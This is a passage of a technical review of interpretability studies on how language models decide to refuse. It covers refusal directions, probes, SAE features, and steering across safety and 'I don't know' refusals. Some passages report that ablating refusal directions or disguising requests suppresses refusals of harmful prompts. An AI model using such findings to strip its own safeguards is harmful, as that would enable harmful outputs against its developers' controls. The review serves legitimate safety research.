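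Ding and colleagues suggest that a refusal signal can fail to produce a refusal when the features that support a harmful answer remain active. Their method therefore switches off features that support the particular answer the model has begun to write, and it strengthens a fixed set of refusal features during the first part of the reply. The combination greatly reduced harmful replies and increased refusals, with little loss of general ability.

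The team selects harmful-answer features separately for each prompt but uses the same refusal features for hate, crime, violence, pornography and self-harm. The success of this fixed set suggests that much of what produces a refusal does not depend on the domain. The prompt-specific features, however, support answering, so they neither trigger refusal nor shape its wording.

It is also hard to tell whether the refusal features represent the decision to refuse or the wording of a refusal. Ding and colleagues found them by averaging activations over the words of four stock refusals and keeping the features that were more active there than in neutral or harmful answers. This method could select a feature for common refusal phrases as easily as a feature for the decision. And because the team used base models, the experiment may show more about how to make a model write a refusal than about how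 a trained assistant decides to refuse.

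## Safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals in matched prompts

Refusals made for different reasons are hard to compare when the prompts also differ in subject and phrasing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Son, Kim and colleagues, addresses this with sets of four prompts that share a topic and a sentence frame. It compares safety refusals with knowledge refusals, in which a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. The team concludes that refusal is a "commit-then-specify" process, in which a shared mechanism commits the model to refusing and features in later layers then specify the reason. The two kinds of refusal do have similar directions on these prompts, but part of the similarity may come from how the team wrote the answerable prompts, and the evidence for a separate late stage is weaker than it looks.

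### Sets of four prompts

Each set contains a request that calls for a knowledge refusal, a request that calls for a safety refusal, and an answerable version of each, which serves as its control. In one example, all four prompts begin "How can I find the phone number for" and end as follows:

| Prompt | Ending | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | the character Zane Carter from the novel "The Lost City" | Refusal, because he doesn't exist |
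| Knowledge control | the Library of Congress | Answer |
| Safety refusal | Sarah Johnson, who lives in my apartment building | Refusal, because her number is private |
| Safety control | my apartment building's management office | Answer |

The team had GPT-4o-mini fill in templates from 20 categories of request, ranging from personal data to malware. Automatic checks cut 600 pairs of refusal prompts to 269 complete sets. The team then kept the 213 sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls.

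Three of the models are ordinary chat models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The other three are copies that the team fine-tuned, first to decline questions beyond the model's knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests. Developers often don't disclose how they taught a model to refuse, so the team uses the copies to help check whether the results merely reflect differences in training.

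Because of this selection, the models refuse every prompt in the 213 sets that contains a reason to refuse and answer every prompt that doesn't, so a direction computed from these sets could represent either the reason or the decision. Telling the two apart would require a crossed design that adds prompts the model answers despite a reason to refuse.

### How similar the two directions are

At each layer, Son and colleagues computed two refusal directions at the end of the prompt, *d*ₖ for knowledge refusals and *d*ₛ for safety refusals. They used the matched controls as the answered prompts.

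The cosine similarity between the safety and "I don't know" refusal directions peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network, at 0.79 in Llama, 0.79 in Qwen and 0.71 in Gemma. In the fine-tuned copies it peaked at 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, so the extra training did not create the similarity. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. These values are well above the average of 0.42 that Joad and colleagues found between their two clusters of refusal directions.

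Three other studies found much less similarity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also used matched prompts. One set replaced the real person, place or work in a factual question with an invented one, and the other replaced the harmful act in an instruction with a harmless one. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) compared refusals of harmful requests with "I don't know" replies. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied maths and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as division by zero.

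| Study | Contrast compared with safety refusal | Models | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Invented and real targets, on the same topic as the safety prompts | Six | 0.70–0.79 at the peak |
| Itai and colleagues | Invented and real entities | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Lack of knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Du and Hu | Impossible and solvable questions | Eleven | 0.09 on average |

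The choice of model can't explain the whole gap. Aaliyan also tested Gemma-2-9B and found a cosine of 0.12, compared with 0.71 for the same model on the quadruples.

The prompts are a more likely explanation. In Itai and colleagues' data, each pair shares a template, but the knowledge pairs have little in common with the safety pairs. In the quadruples, all four prompts share a topic, which may remove noise that hides a real similarity in the other studies. But sharing a topic also means an unintended difference between refused prompts and their controls can enter both directions.

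The telephone example contains such a difference. Both refused prompts ask about an individual, and both controls ask about an institution. The team's instructions to GPT-4o-mini encouraged this, because they recommended public institutions and official bodies for both kinds of control. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length *g* and a part of its own of length *u*, all perpendicular to one another. Then

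cosine = *g*² / (*g*² + *u*²)

A cosine of 0.75 requires *g* to be about 1.7 times *u*. The shared part could be a common decision to refuse, a contrast between individuals and institutions, or both.

Du and Hu show how large this kind of effect can be. With the full activations, the cosine between their two directions averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. On average, about 81% of the cosine's size came from dimensions along which answerable prompts differ among themselves, which mostly reflect topic, format and syntax. Removing those dimensions from the direction for impossible questions left the 0.09 in the table, but could also have discarded part of a real shared refusal signal. Recognising that a question is impossible also differs from refusing it, since the models often answered anyway. But a direction built from replies that did point out the problem had a similarly low cosine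 with the safety direction, at 0.08.

Son and colleagues also considered whether the shared sentence frames make the activations similar. They reasoned that if the frames alone explained the similarity, the two controls in a set should be at least as similar to each other as the two refused prompts are. The controls were more similar at every layer of all six models. The team concludes that this rules out the frames as an explanation, although it is the result they said the frames would produce. Subtracting the controls should remove most of the effect of the frames anyway, but it would not remove a contrast between individuals and institutions.

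They also describe a significance test that randomly swaps the knowledge and safety labels within each set. After the swaps, each direction is an average over both kinds of refusal, which pushes their cosine towards 1. The test could therefore show that the directions differ, but not that they are similar.

Interventions give mixed evidence about how much the two kinds of refusal share. When Aaliyan ablated the safety direction in Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%, while "I don't know" replies rose from 82% to 88%, which is within the margin of error. Itai and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-4B along either the safety direction or the "I don't know" direction affected both kinds of refusal, while random directions had no clear effect. When they asked who played an invented film character, the model first replied that it could not recall the character, but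 after they subtracted the safety direction it named an actress who doesn't exist.

The two results may be compatible. Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, while subtracting a fixed amount can make it strongly negative. A model might still give "I don't know" replies when the safety component is zero, but stop giving them when subtraction pushes that component far below its normal range.

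### Common and specific parts

Son and colleagues next split each direction into a common part and a specific part. Let *k* and *s* be the two directions, each rescaled to length 1, and let *c* be their cosine. The common direction lies halfway between them:

*b* = (*k* + *s*) / |*k* + *s*|

They report that, at the peak layer, the component of each direction along *b* has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remaining, specific component 0.32 to 0.39. They conclude that the common component dominates but the specific component is real.

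Both lengths follow from the cosine alone. Since |*k* + *s*|² = 2 + 2*c*, the common part has length

*k*·*b* = (1 + *c*) / √(2 + 2*c*) = √((1 + *c*)/2)

and by Pythagoras the specific part has length √((1 − *c*)/2). The same holds for *s*. Some values:

| Cosine | Common part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

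The top two rows reproduce the published ranges, so the split adds no evidence beyond the cosine. Even two perpendicular directions, which have nothing in common, would score 0.71 on the common part.

The specific parts are also less separate than their names suggest. Working out what is left of each direction gives

*k* − (*k*·*b*)*b* = (*k* − *s*)/2

*s* − (*s*·*b*)*b* = (*s* − *k*)/2

The knowledge-specific and safety-specific directions are the same vector with opposite signs, regardless of what the model does internally. If a model had one feature for uncertainty and an unrelated feature for policy, this method would merge them into a single contrast.

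### Why safety probes transfer better

Son and colleagues first compared probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, with probes trained on shuffled labels. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A probe trained to tell refusals of both kinds from answered prompts beat its shuffled version by about 0.45. A probe trained to tell knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. If the shuffled probes scored near 0.5, as chance predicts, the real ones scored about 0.95 and 0.61.

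They then trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety | Knowledge | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge | Safety | 0.58–0.63 |

Safety probes work about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but knowledge probes do little better than guessing on safety refusals. The gap also appeared in the two newer models, in 125 further sets based on XSTest, and after the team reversed the order of fine-tuning.

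The team explains the gap in transfer by proposing that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals rely more on a later stage that assesses whether the model can answer. Their results give this little support. The shared direction lies halfway between the directions for the two kinds of refusal, so the split makes the shared component equally large for both. The gap is also present from the early layers, well before the late stage that is supposed to explain it.

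A simpler explanation is that the knowledge probes detect whether a prompt contains a familiar name. The instructions given to GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured widely known entities for the knowledge controls, whereas a safety control could concern the user's own building or records. Language models do represent whether an entity is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes SAE features in Gemma models that are active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones.

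An invented example with two numbers per prompt shows how this could produce the results:

| Prompt | Refusal | Well-known name |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge control | 0 | 1 |
| Safety refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Safety control | 0 | 0 |

With the refusal value as the first coordinate and the name value as the second, the knowledge direction is (1, −1) and the safety direction is (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.71. If the name is the more reliable cue, the knowledge probe will give it more weight. Suppose its score is the refusal value minus twice the name value. Knowledge refusals then score 1 and their controls score −2, so the cut-off is the midpoint, −0.5. Safety refusals score 1 and safety controls score 0, both above the cut-off, so the probe labels every safety prompt a refusal and is right half the time. The safety probe uses only the refusal value and classifies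 all the knowledge prompts correctly.

The two kinds of refusal are also indistinguishable in the example, which is consistent with the low score of the probe that had to separate them. Both kinds rely equally on the refusal component, so the transfer gap is not evidence that one relies on it more. The numbers would be the same if the middle column recorded whether the prompt asks about an individual rather than an institution, so the example does not require a refusal component.

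Familiarity may still affect whether a model declines to answer. Kazei cites work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known entities suppress a default tendency to decline. A knowledge probe that detects familiar names could then be detecting the trigger for a knowledge refusal, as the specific-trigger account suggests.

Some of the knowledge prompts may also contain hints of harm, which would help the safety probes transfer. The categories include phishing, forged documents and weapons, and a request in one of these can look harmful even if its target is invented. The team's filter required the models to refuse the knowledge prompts, but not to give a lack of knowledge as the reason.

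A comparison with shuffled labels shows only that the activations carry some information about the labels, not which cue a probe uses. Kazei used a stricter test on smaller models. He trained probes to separate refusals from wrong answers, both of which occur when a model lacks the right answer, and compared the probes with classifiers that used only the prompt and its category. The probes outperformed the classifiers by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma-2-2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama-3.2-3B, which is within the noise. The same comparison on the quadruples would show how much the probes learn from the wording of the prompts.

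### Divergence in the late layers

The claim that a model specifies its ground late rests mainly on a graph of projections. Son and colleagues took the knowledge-specific direction at the final layer as a fixed reference, *d*ᵣ, and at every layer computed

*p*ₖ = *d*ₖ·*d*ᵣ and *p*ₛ = *d*ₛ·*d*ᵣ

Both *p*ₖ and *p*ₛ stay near zero through most of the network. In the last few layers, *p*ₖ becomes positive and *p*ₛ becomes negative. The team infers that the difference between the two grounds for refusal emerges sharply near the end.

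Part of this pattern follows from the method. At the final layer, the reference points from the safety direction towards the knowledge direction, so *p*ₖ must be positive and *p*ₛ negative whenever the two directions differ. Earlier layers may also represent the same difference along other directions, which a final-layer reference would miss.

Another problem is that the team did not rescale *d*ₖ and *d*ₛ for this measurement. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations and the differences between them tend to grow with depth. If the specific part makes up 0.35 of the knowledge direction at every layer, always along the reference, and the direction's length grows from 1 to 40, the projection rises from 0.35 to 14. On a graph scaled to fit 14, the early values look like zero, even though the relation between the two kinds of refusal is the same at every layer. Itai and colleagues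 rescaled their directions to length 1 because the lengths varied between layers.

Son and colleagues repeated the analysis with reference directions from other layers, and the divergence was still concentrated in the later layers. The choice of the final layer as the reference is therefore unlikely to explain the result on its own. Growth across layers is still a possible explanation, because it would enlarge the late projections whichever layer supplied the reference.

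The cosine between the two directions is unaffected by length, and it gives less support for a sharp split. The team reports that the cosine stays high after its peak. Even if it fell from 0.75 to 0.60, the specific part would rise only from 0.35 to 0.45.

The last point on Son and colleagues' graph may be on a different scale from the others. Kazei notes that the last-layer activation he stored had already passed through the model's final rescaling step, and Son and colleagues may have stored theirs in the same way.

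### Reading the directions as words

The team interpreted the final-layer directions with the logit lens. This method takes the step that converts the model's last activation into a score for every token, applies it to a direction instead, and lists the tokens whose scores the direction raises or lowers the most.

In the fine-tuned Llama, the common direction promoted "sorry", "regret" and "currently" and suppressed "yes", "sure" and "certainly". In the contrast between the two kinds of refusal, "based" and "presently" were associated with "I don't know" refusals, and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" with safety refusals.

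We should expect the second list if the ground for refusing shapes the wording. The first list supports the commit-then-specify account less, because words like "sorry" are part of how a refusal is expressed. If both kinds of refusal start with an apology, they will share a late-layer direction for apologising even if the model made the two decisions differently. Arditi and colleagues excluded late layers from their search for a refusal direction to avoid directions that merely reflect the output. In Kazei's study, the ten tokens that Qwen3-1.7B's refusal direction promoted most were all versions of "as", because the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff".

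Son and colleagues also looked for the components that produce the late difference. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the team ablated those that contributed most to the knowledge-specific direction. In most cases, this lowered the projection on that direction more than ablating random heads did. This was nearly guaranteed, because they had chosen the heads for their contribution to that projection. In the fine-tuned Gemma, the ablation raised the projection for safety prompts. The team did not measure whether any of these ablations changed what the models wrote.

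### Effects on the replies

Only steering provides evidence about the models' replies. The team added each direction to activations on the control prompts, which the models normally answer. Refusals rose sharply in the fine-tuned Llama, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma, so the directions may not work the same way in all three models.

The study identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately". A direction that promotes apologies would raise the refusal count even if the model went on to answer. This is a serious weakness in a study of the decision to refuse, because in Kazei's experiments, forcing a reply to open with a refusal often still led to an answer.

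The evidence that the specific directions change the stated reason comes from one matched pair of prompts. Steering towards the knowledge end made the replies refer more to missing information, and steering towards the safety end made them refer more to safety. This is consistent with larger experiments by Joad and colleagues, in which the choice of direction often changed the reason stated in Gemma's refusals. But one pair isn't enough to tell how often the effect occurs, or whether the same steering also changes the probability of refusing.

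The quadruples could also provide evidence about domains. Each of the 20 categories contains 6 to 22 sets, so the team could have compared safety refusals about personal data with those about malware, but they pooled the categories.

The study also uses whole directions rather than an SAE, so it can't show whether the common part is one feature or several. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) used an SAE for a similar problem, separating refusal features from hallucination features in attention heads involved in both.

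Kazei used an SAE to break down the direction for knowledge refusals in Qwen3-1.7B and found several features, including ones for hedging, official language, politeness, apology and the opening word. The opener feature was active on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers, and adding its direction changed the first word to a refusal opener on all 30 test questions. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but the refusals never contained the words associated with it, and adding its direction never produced an apology. If the common direction in the quadruples contains similar features, much of what knowledge and safety refusals share could be a formal, apologetic tone.

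## From recognising harm to the first words of a refusal

Domain-specific features could act before a model decides to refuse, by detecting the reason for refusing, or afterwards, by shaping the reply. According to Son and colleagues, the model specifies its reason in the last few layers, after the decision. But in studies of harmful requests, models represent harm separately from refusal, and changing the harm features changes whether the model refuses, which suggests an earlier role. This evidence mostly supports the specific-trigger account, but some triggers also change what the refusal is about, and it is hard to separate the decision from the wording.

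### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

The chat format adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's text with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, where most refusal studies measure them. It uses the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

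The most informative prompts were those on which harmfulness and refusal disagree, namely harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. For each of these, the team computed

*s* = cos(*x*, mean on refused harmful prompts) − cos(*x*, mean on answered harmless prompts)

A positive *s* means that the activation *x* is closer to those of refused harmful prompts. On average, the prompts fell as follows:

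| Prompts | At the end of the user's text | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations therefore group mainly by harmfulness at the first position and mainly by refusal at the second. The choice of prompts may explain why the grouping by refusal seems to conflict with Joad and colleagues' finding that the usual refusal direction has little in common with refusals of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless prompts from those in XSTest that look harmful, and Joad and colleagues also found that refusals of such prompts have a much higher cosine with the usual direction. Harmless requests that a model refuses for other reasons might group differently.

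Results for individual prompts also varied more than the averages suggest. When Zhao and colleagues classified prompts using the activations at the end of the user's text, they correctly classified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Guessing would give 50%. Many of these requests came from categories that models often answer, so the models may not have represented them as harmful. The claim that a model recognises harm and answers anyway is therefore well supported only for Llama 2. The evidence that models refuse requests they represent as harmless is better, since the method correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused.

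Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering it along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

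To test whether the two directions have different effects, the team followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the request was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions simply made the model decline, the answer should have been "No" in both cases.

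The comparison is not quite even, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt. When added to the earlier tokens alone, the refusal direction had almost no effect. Adding a direction at the end of the prompt affects the answer more directly, and might favour "No" simply because it is a negative word. They describe the refusal direction as carrying mainly surface-level signals of refusal, which would place it closer to the expression of a refusal than to the decision to refuse.

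### Differences between kinds of harm

Some of the most direct evidence on domains comes from the same study, in which Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions separately for each category in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by subject. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with those of the other categories (an angle of about 53°). The refusal direction for the same category had an average cosine of 0.89 with the others (about 27°), close to the 0.92 that Joad and colleagues found between hate speech and crime. We would expect this pattern if different kinds of harm triggered the same general decision to refuse.

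The team then tested whether the harmfulness directions transfer between categories. They asked Qwen2 whether requests involving hate, harassment or violence could cause harm, and subtracted harmfulness directions from various categories:

| Source of the subtracted direction | Requests judged harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
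| Political campaigning | 32% |

Transfer was complete from one category and poor from another, so Qwen2 does not seem to rely on a single general representation of harm.

The differences between categories may partly reflect topic rather than harm, since a difference of averages also includes whatever distinguishes violence as a subject. Topic is probably more prominent at the end of the user's text than at the fixed tokens that follow, which would lower the cosines between harmfulness directions even if the model represented harm in only one way. The transfer test has the same problem, because the model may judge a request harmless once it no longer represents the request's violent subject. This may not matter much for the specific-trigger account, since a topic can itself trigger refusal. The test also measured judgements of harm rather than refusals, which is a more serious gap.

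### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues measured the step from harm to refusal with SAE features. They used the seven CatQA categories that their models refused most reliably, suppressed the features specific to each category, and recorded how much the features common to all seven weakened at the end of the prompt. If the common features have total strength *A* before the intervention and *A*′ after it, then

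suppression = (*A* − *A*′) / *A*

They also recorded the fall in the probability of "I", the first token of refusals such as "I cannot". As a control, they suppressed random sets of features 100 times larger. The averages over the seven categories were:

| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression of the common features | Fall in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Category-specific | 0.48 | 0.71 |
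| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Category-specific | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the category-specific features affect refusal, as the specific-trigger account predicts. Features that only shaped the wording should not have affected the common features, and would be unlikely to change an opening that refusals in every category share.

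The comparison with random features makes the result look stronger than it is. Yeo and colleagues drew all their candidates from features whose directions are close to the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.19 for the category-specific features and 0.23 for the common ones. Suppressing these features therefore removes a little of the refusal direction itself, whether or not the model uses them to detect harm, while random features presumably point elsewhere. Random features with the same cosine similarity would be a fairer control.

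A second experiment compared harmful requests in disguised wording, which the models answered, with plain versions of the same requests, which they refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised versions, but the harm features were only 10% weaker. We should expect roughly this if recognition and refusal are separate stages and a model can recognise harm without refusing. In Gemma, the disguise weakened the refusal features by 73% and the harm features by 49%. Zhao and colleagues also found mixed results. Some disguised requests still looked harmful at the end of the user's text, but persuasive rewordings sometimes made the request look harmless even there.

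Yeo and colleagues also found features shared by several, but not all, of the seven categories, with labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences". They suggest that a model might go from harm to legality, then to consequences, then to refusal. They did not test this chain, and a feature for legal terminology could just as well supply the legal vocabulary of the reply.

### Triggers that change what the refusal is about

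Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for triggers without requiring them to resemble the refusal direction. They measured how strongly Gemma-2-2B's activation pointed along that direction at the end of the prompt, and computed the gradient *g* of this quantity with respect to activations in an early layer. The gradient gives the change in the later refusal signal for any small change in the earlier activation. For feature *i*, with direction *d*ᵢ,

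effect per unit of strength ≈ *g*·*d*ᵢ

They applied this to three harmless requests that Gemma normally answers. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the feature with the largest effect was one for sexual content, followed by features for sexual violence and domination. Features for social gestures, farewells and greetings had the most negative effects. The team then added individual features while Gemma read the prompt, but not while it wrote the reply. Gemma refused, and its refusals matched the added feature:

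| Request | Added feature | Subject of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content | Sexually explicit material |
| Hugging a person | Sexual violence | Hugging someone in a harmful way |
| Testing a new bacterium in a lab | Infectious disease | A potentially dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to pay | Scam | How to scam people |
| Getting a client to pay | Hiding | Concealing where money came from |

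Steering along the general refusal direction also produced refusals, but without these themes. For the payment request, Gemma declined to help but acknowledged that charging for a service is legitimate.

These features partly fit the specific-trigger account, because they make the model refuse and differ from request to request. But they also change the wording of the refusal, which triggers do not do under that account. In the earlier identity, adding the scam feature changes both P(*R* | *p*) and P(*y* | *R*, *p*).

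However, this does not require the features to have a separate role in writing refusals. With the scam feature active, Gemma may have treated the request as one about scamming and worded its refusal as it would for any such request. The simplest account already allows the perceived topic to determine the wording. The two accounts can be combined if a domain feature changes the perceived topic, which then affects both the decision and the wording.

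A reader who commented on the study warned that models often seem to refuse first and generate a justification afterwards, so the text of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. The causal claim does not depend on the text, because adding the features did produce refusals, and randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal. But the team wrote the three prompts by hand to be borderline between answering and refusing, and Gemma answered all of them without steering. The experiment therefore shows which features can trigger a refusal, but it does not establish which features cause refusals when Gemma is not steered.

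### Whether the first word is the decision

Kazei studied how the decision to refuse becomes text, using the feature that produces the opening word of Qwen3-1.7B's "I don't know" refusals. He pushed activations towards refusal along three directions, 50° to 81° apart: one from a probe, one from this feature, and one that he optimised to produce the opener. On questions that the model had been answering wrongly, all three produced the opener almost every time but a refusal only about a third of the time. Inserting the opener at the start of the reply, without changing the activations, also led to a refusal about a third of the time.

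Kazei concludes that these directions work by selecting the first token, after which the model continues as it normally would. His SAE captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it may have missed other features with a causal role.

If the decision to refuse were nothing more than the choice of the first token, the hypothesis would be in trouble, because choosing a word is already part of the expression. Kazei's own results provide the best reply. Let *o* be the event that the reply starts with the refusal opener. Then

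P(*R* | *p*) = P(*o* | *p*) × P(*R* | *o*, *p*) + P(not *o* | *p*) × P(*R* | not *o*, *p*)

If choosing the opener were the whole decision, P(*R* | *o*, *p*) would be about the same for every prompt. It varies widely:

| Normal outcome for the question | Push | Replies with the opener | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Towards refusal | 100% | 30% |
| Correct answer | Towards refusal | 100% | 13% |
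| Refusal | Away from refusal | 0% | 17% |

The first row is 100% by definition, since these are the questions that Qwen normally refuses. But the same opening word leads to a refusal on some questions and an answer on others, so something else about the model's state must matter too. In the last row, most refusals disappeared without the opening word, so it still matters a great deal.

Models can also refuse without a stock opener, as Kim and Kim's rationale-only models did for nearly all harmful requests. Because the decision to refuse can lead to many different first words, it can't be identical to any one of them.

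This reply may not carry over fully to safety refusals, which Kazei did not study. "As of" can easily introduce an answer, as in "As of 2024, the record is …", while "I can't help with that" is harder to follow with an answer. If a model nearly always refuses in the same words, it might be impossible at the first token to distinguish choosing the opener from deciding to refuse.

### Open answers and multiple-choice answers

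Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tracked how the first token of a refusal develops across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, and made an open-ended version by removing the options. They measured the probability of a typical refusal opener, such as "I", at each layer with a tuned lens, which translates a middle layer's activation into a prediction of the next token.

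In the open-ended version, this probability rose gradually through the layers, and it rose further for questions the model usually refused. The pattern was similar in all three subjects. In the multiple-choice version, the probability stayed near zero, while the probability of the correct letter jumped within a few layers. The models almost never refused to choose a letter, even on questions they usually refused in the open-ended version. How often they refused a question in that version was unrelated to whether they chose the correct letter. The instruction to reply with a letter, rather than the presence of the options, accounted for most of the effect.

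A multiple-choice score measures what a model knows but gives almost no information about whether the model would refuse the same question in ordinary use. A study that looks for refusal features in activations from multiple-choice prompts could miss features that matter in open answers. In Llama, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of about 0.11 with the refusal direction in the open-ended version and about 0.04 in the multiple-choice version, compared with about 0.03 for harmless questions. The results for Qwen were much weaker, and the team calls them only suggestive.

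Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they ablated the attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opener rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads had little effect. This supports some competition, but the refusal opener gained only about a third of the probability that the correct letter lost. The team did not measure the harmfulness direction, so the letter format might interfere with recognising harm, with deciding to refuse, or with both.

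The similar build-up in three subjects is consistent with a shared decision to refuse, but is weak evidence for one. The measure tracks an opening word common to refusals in all three subjects, and separate mechanisms could each lead gradually to that word. The curve is also an average over many questions, so it could look gradual even if each question switched abruptly to refusal. For example, if ten questions switched one layer apart, the average would rise by 0.1 per layer.

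### Reasoning before the reply

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so the decision is more clearly separated from the first word of the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open models. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five replies from each chain, then scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the chain affects the outcome, replies from the same chain should have more similar scores than replies to the same prompt across all chains.

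Fixing the chain reduced the spread in all four models. Some of the reduction comes from comparing smaller groups. If a model complied at random half the time and the chain had no influence, the standard deviation would average about 0.49 over 25 replies and 0.43 over 5. But for some prompts in each model, the standard deviation fell from around 0.5 to almost zero, which group size can't explain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the standard deviation for a fixed chain averaged only 0.003. The outcome was almost settled before the reply began, so in this model the decision can't be the choice of the reply's first token.

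A chance difference in the wording of the chain of thought can help cause the decision whether to refuse, whereas the hypothesis has the decision come before the wording. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at prompts where the chain of thought made the most difference. In a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and sentences with very similar meanings could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually. The team did not compare domains, so it is unclear whether wording affects the decision more often in some subjects than in others.

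A reasoning model can also show internal signs of refusing and then comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model was to refuse, and applied the probe throughout the chain of thought. In several models with weak safety training, the estimate rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the reply. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. Further training on 700 examples, chosen for having the largest drops, reduced harmful replies in two models from 19–38% to 3–6%. Training on the full set of about 40,000 reduced them to 1–2.5%. Yin and colleagues infer that the models with weak safety training already had most of what they needed to refuse.

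They describe the high estimate as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may have detected harm instead. Many refusal directions mix harm and refusal in the same way. On that reading, the models recognised that the request was harmful but never decided to refuse it, as with the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered in Zhao and colleagues' study. The prompt stayed the same while the estimate dropped sharply, so the probe was not simply detecting harmful words in it. The drop does not show whether the model abandoned a decision to refuse or stopped representing the harm as it turned to the reply.

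## Measurements that would separate decision from wording

A feature that is active on refused requests about crime could represent the topic, trigger the refusal or shape its wording. To find out which, an experiment has to independently vary the subject of a request, the reason for refusing it and the words of the refusal. It also has to measure an intervention's effect on whether the model refuses separately from its effect on the wording of the remaining refusals.

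### Crossing domain, ground and wording

Suppose researchers write 50 requests for each of the 12 combinations of four domains (crime, hate speech, biology and medicine) and three grounds for refusal (harm, lack of ability and missing information). Each request has a closely matched answerable version, as in the sets of four prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. That study also grouped its prompts by the user's goal, such as looking up contact details. Using the same goals in every domain would keep the task constant while the subject changes.

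The researchers then add an instruction about wording. One version requires any refusal to be exactly "I can't help with that request." A second requires "This falls outside my role." A third leaves the wording free. Including the answerable versions, there are 3,600 prompts.

Within one domain and ground, switching between the two required sentences changes only the wording, so features that change with the sentence are candidate expression features. Requiring the same sentence across domains keeps the wording constant, so features that remain domain-specific are not expression features in the hypothesis's sense. They may be triggers or may just represent the topic. However, a feature that normally supplies legal vocabulary could stay active while the instruction blocks its effect, so researchers should also weaken the feature when no sentence is required and see whether the text changes.

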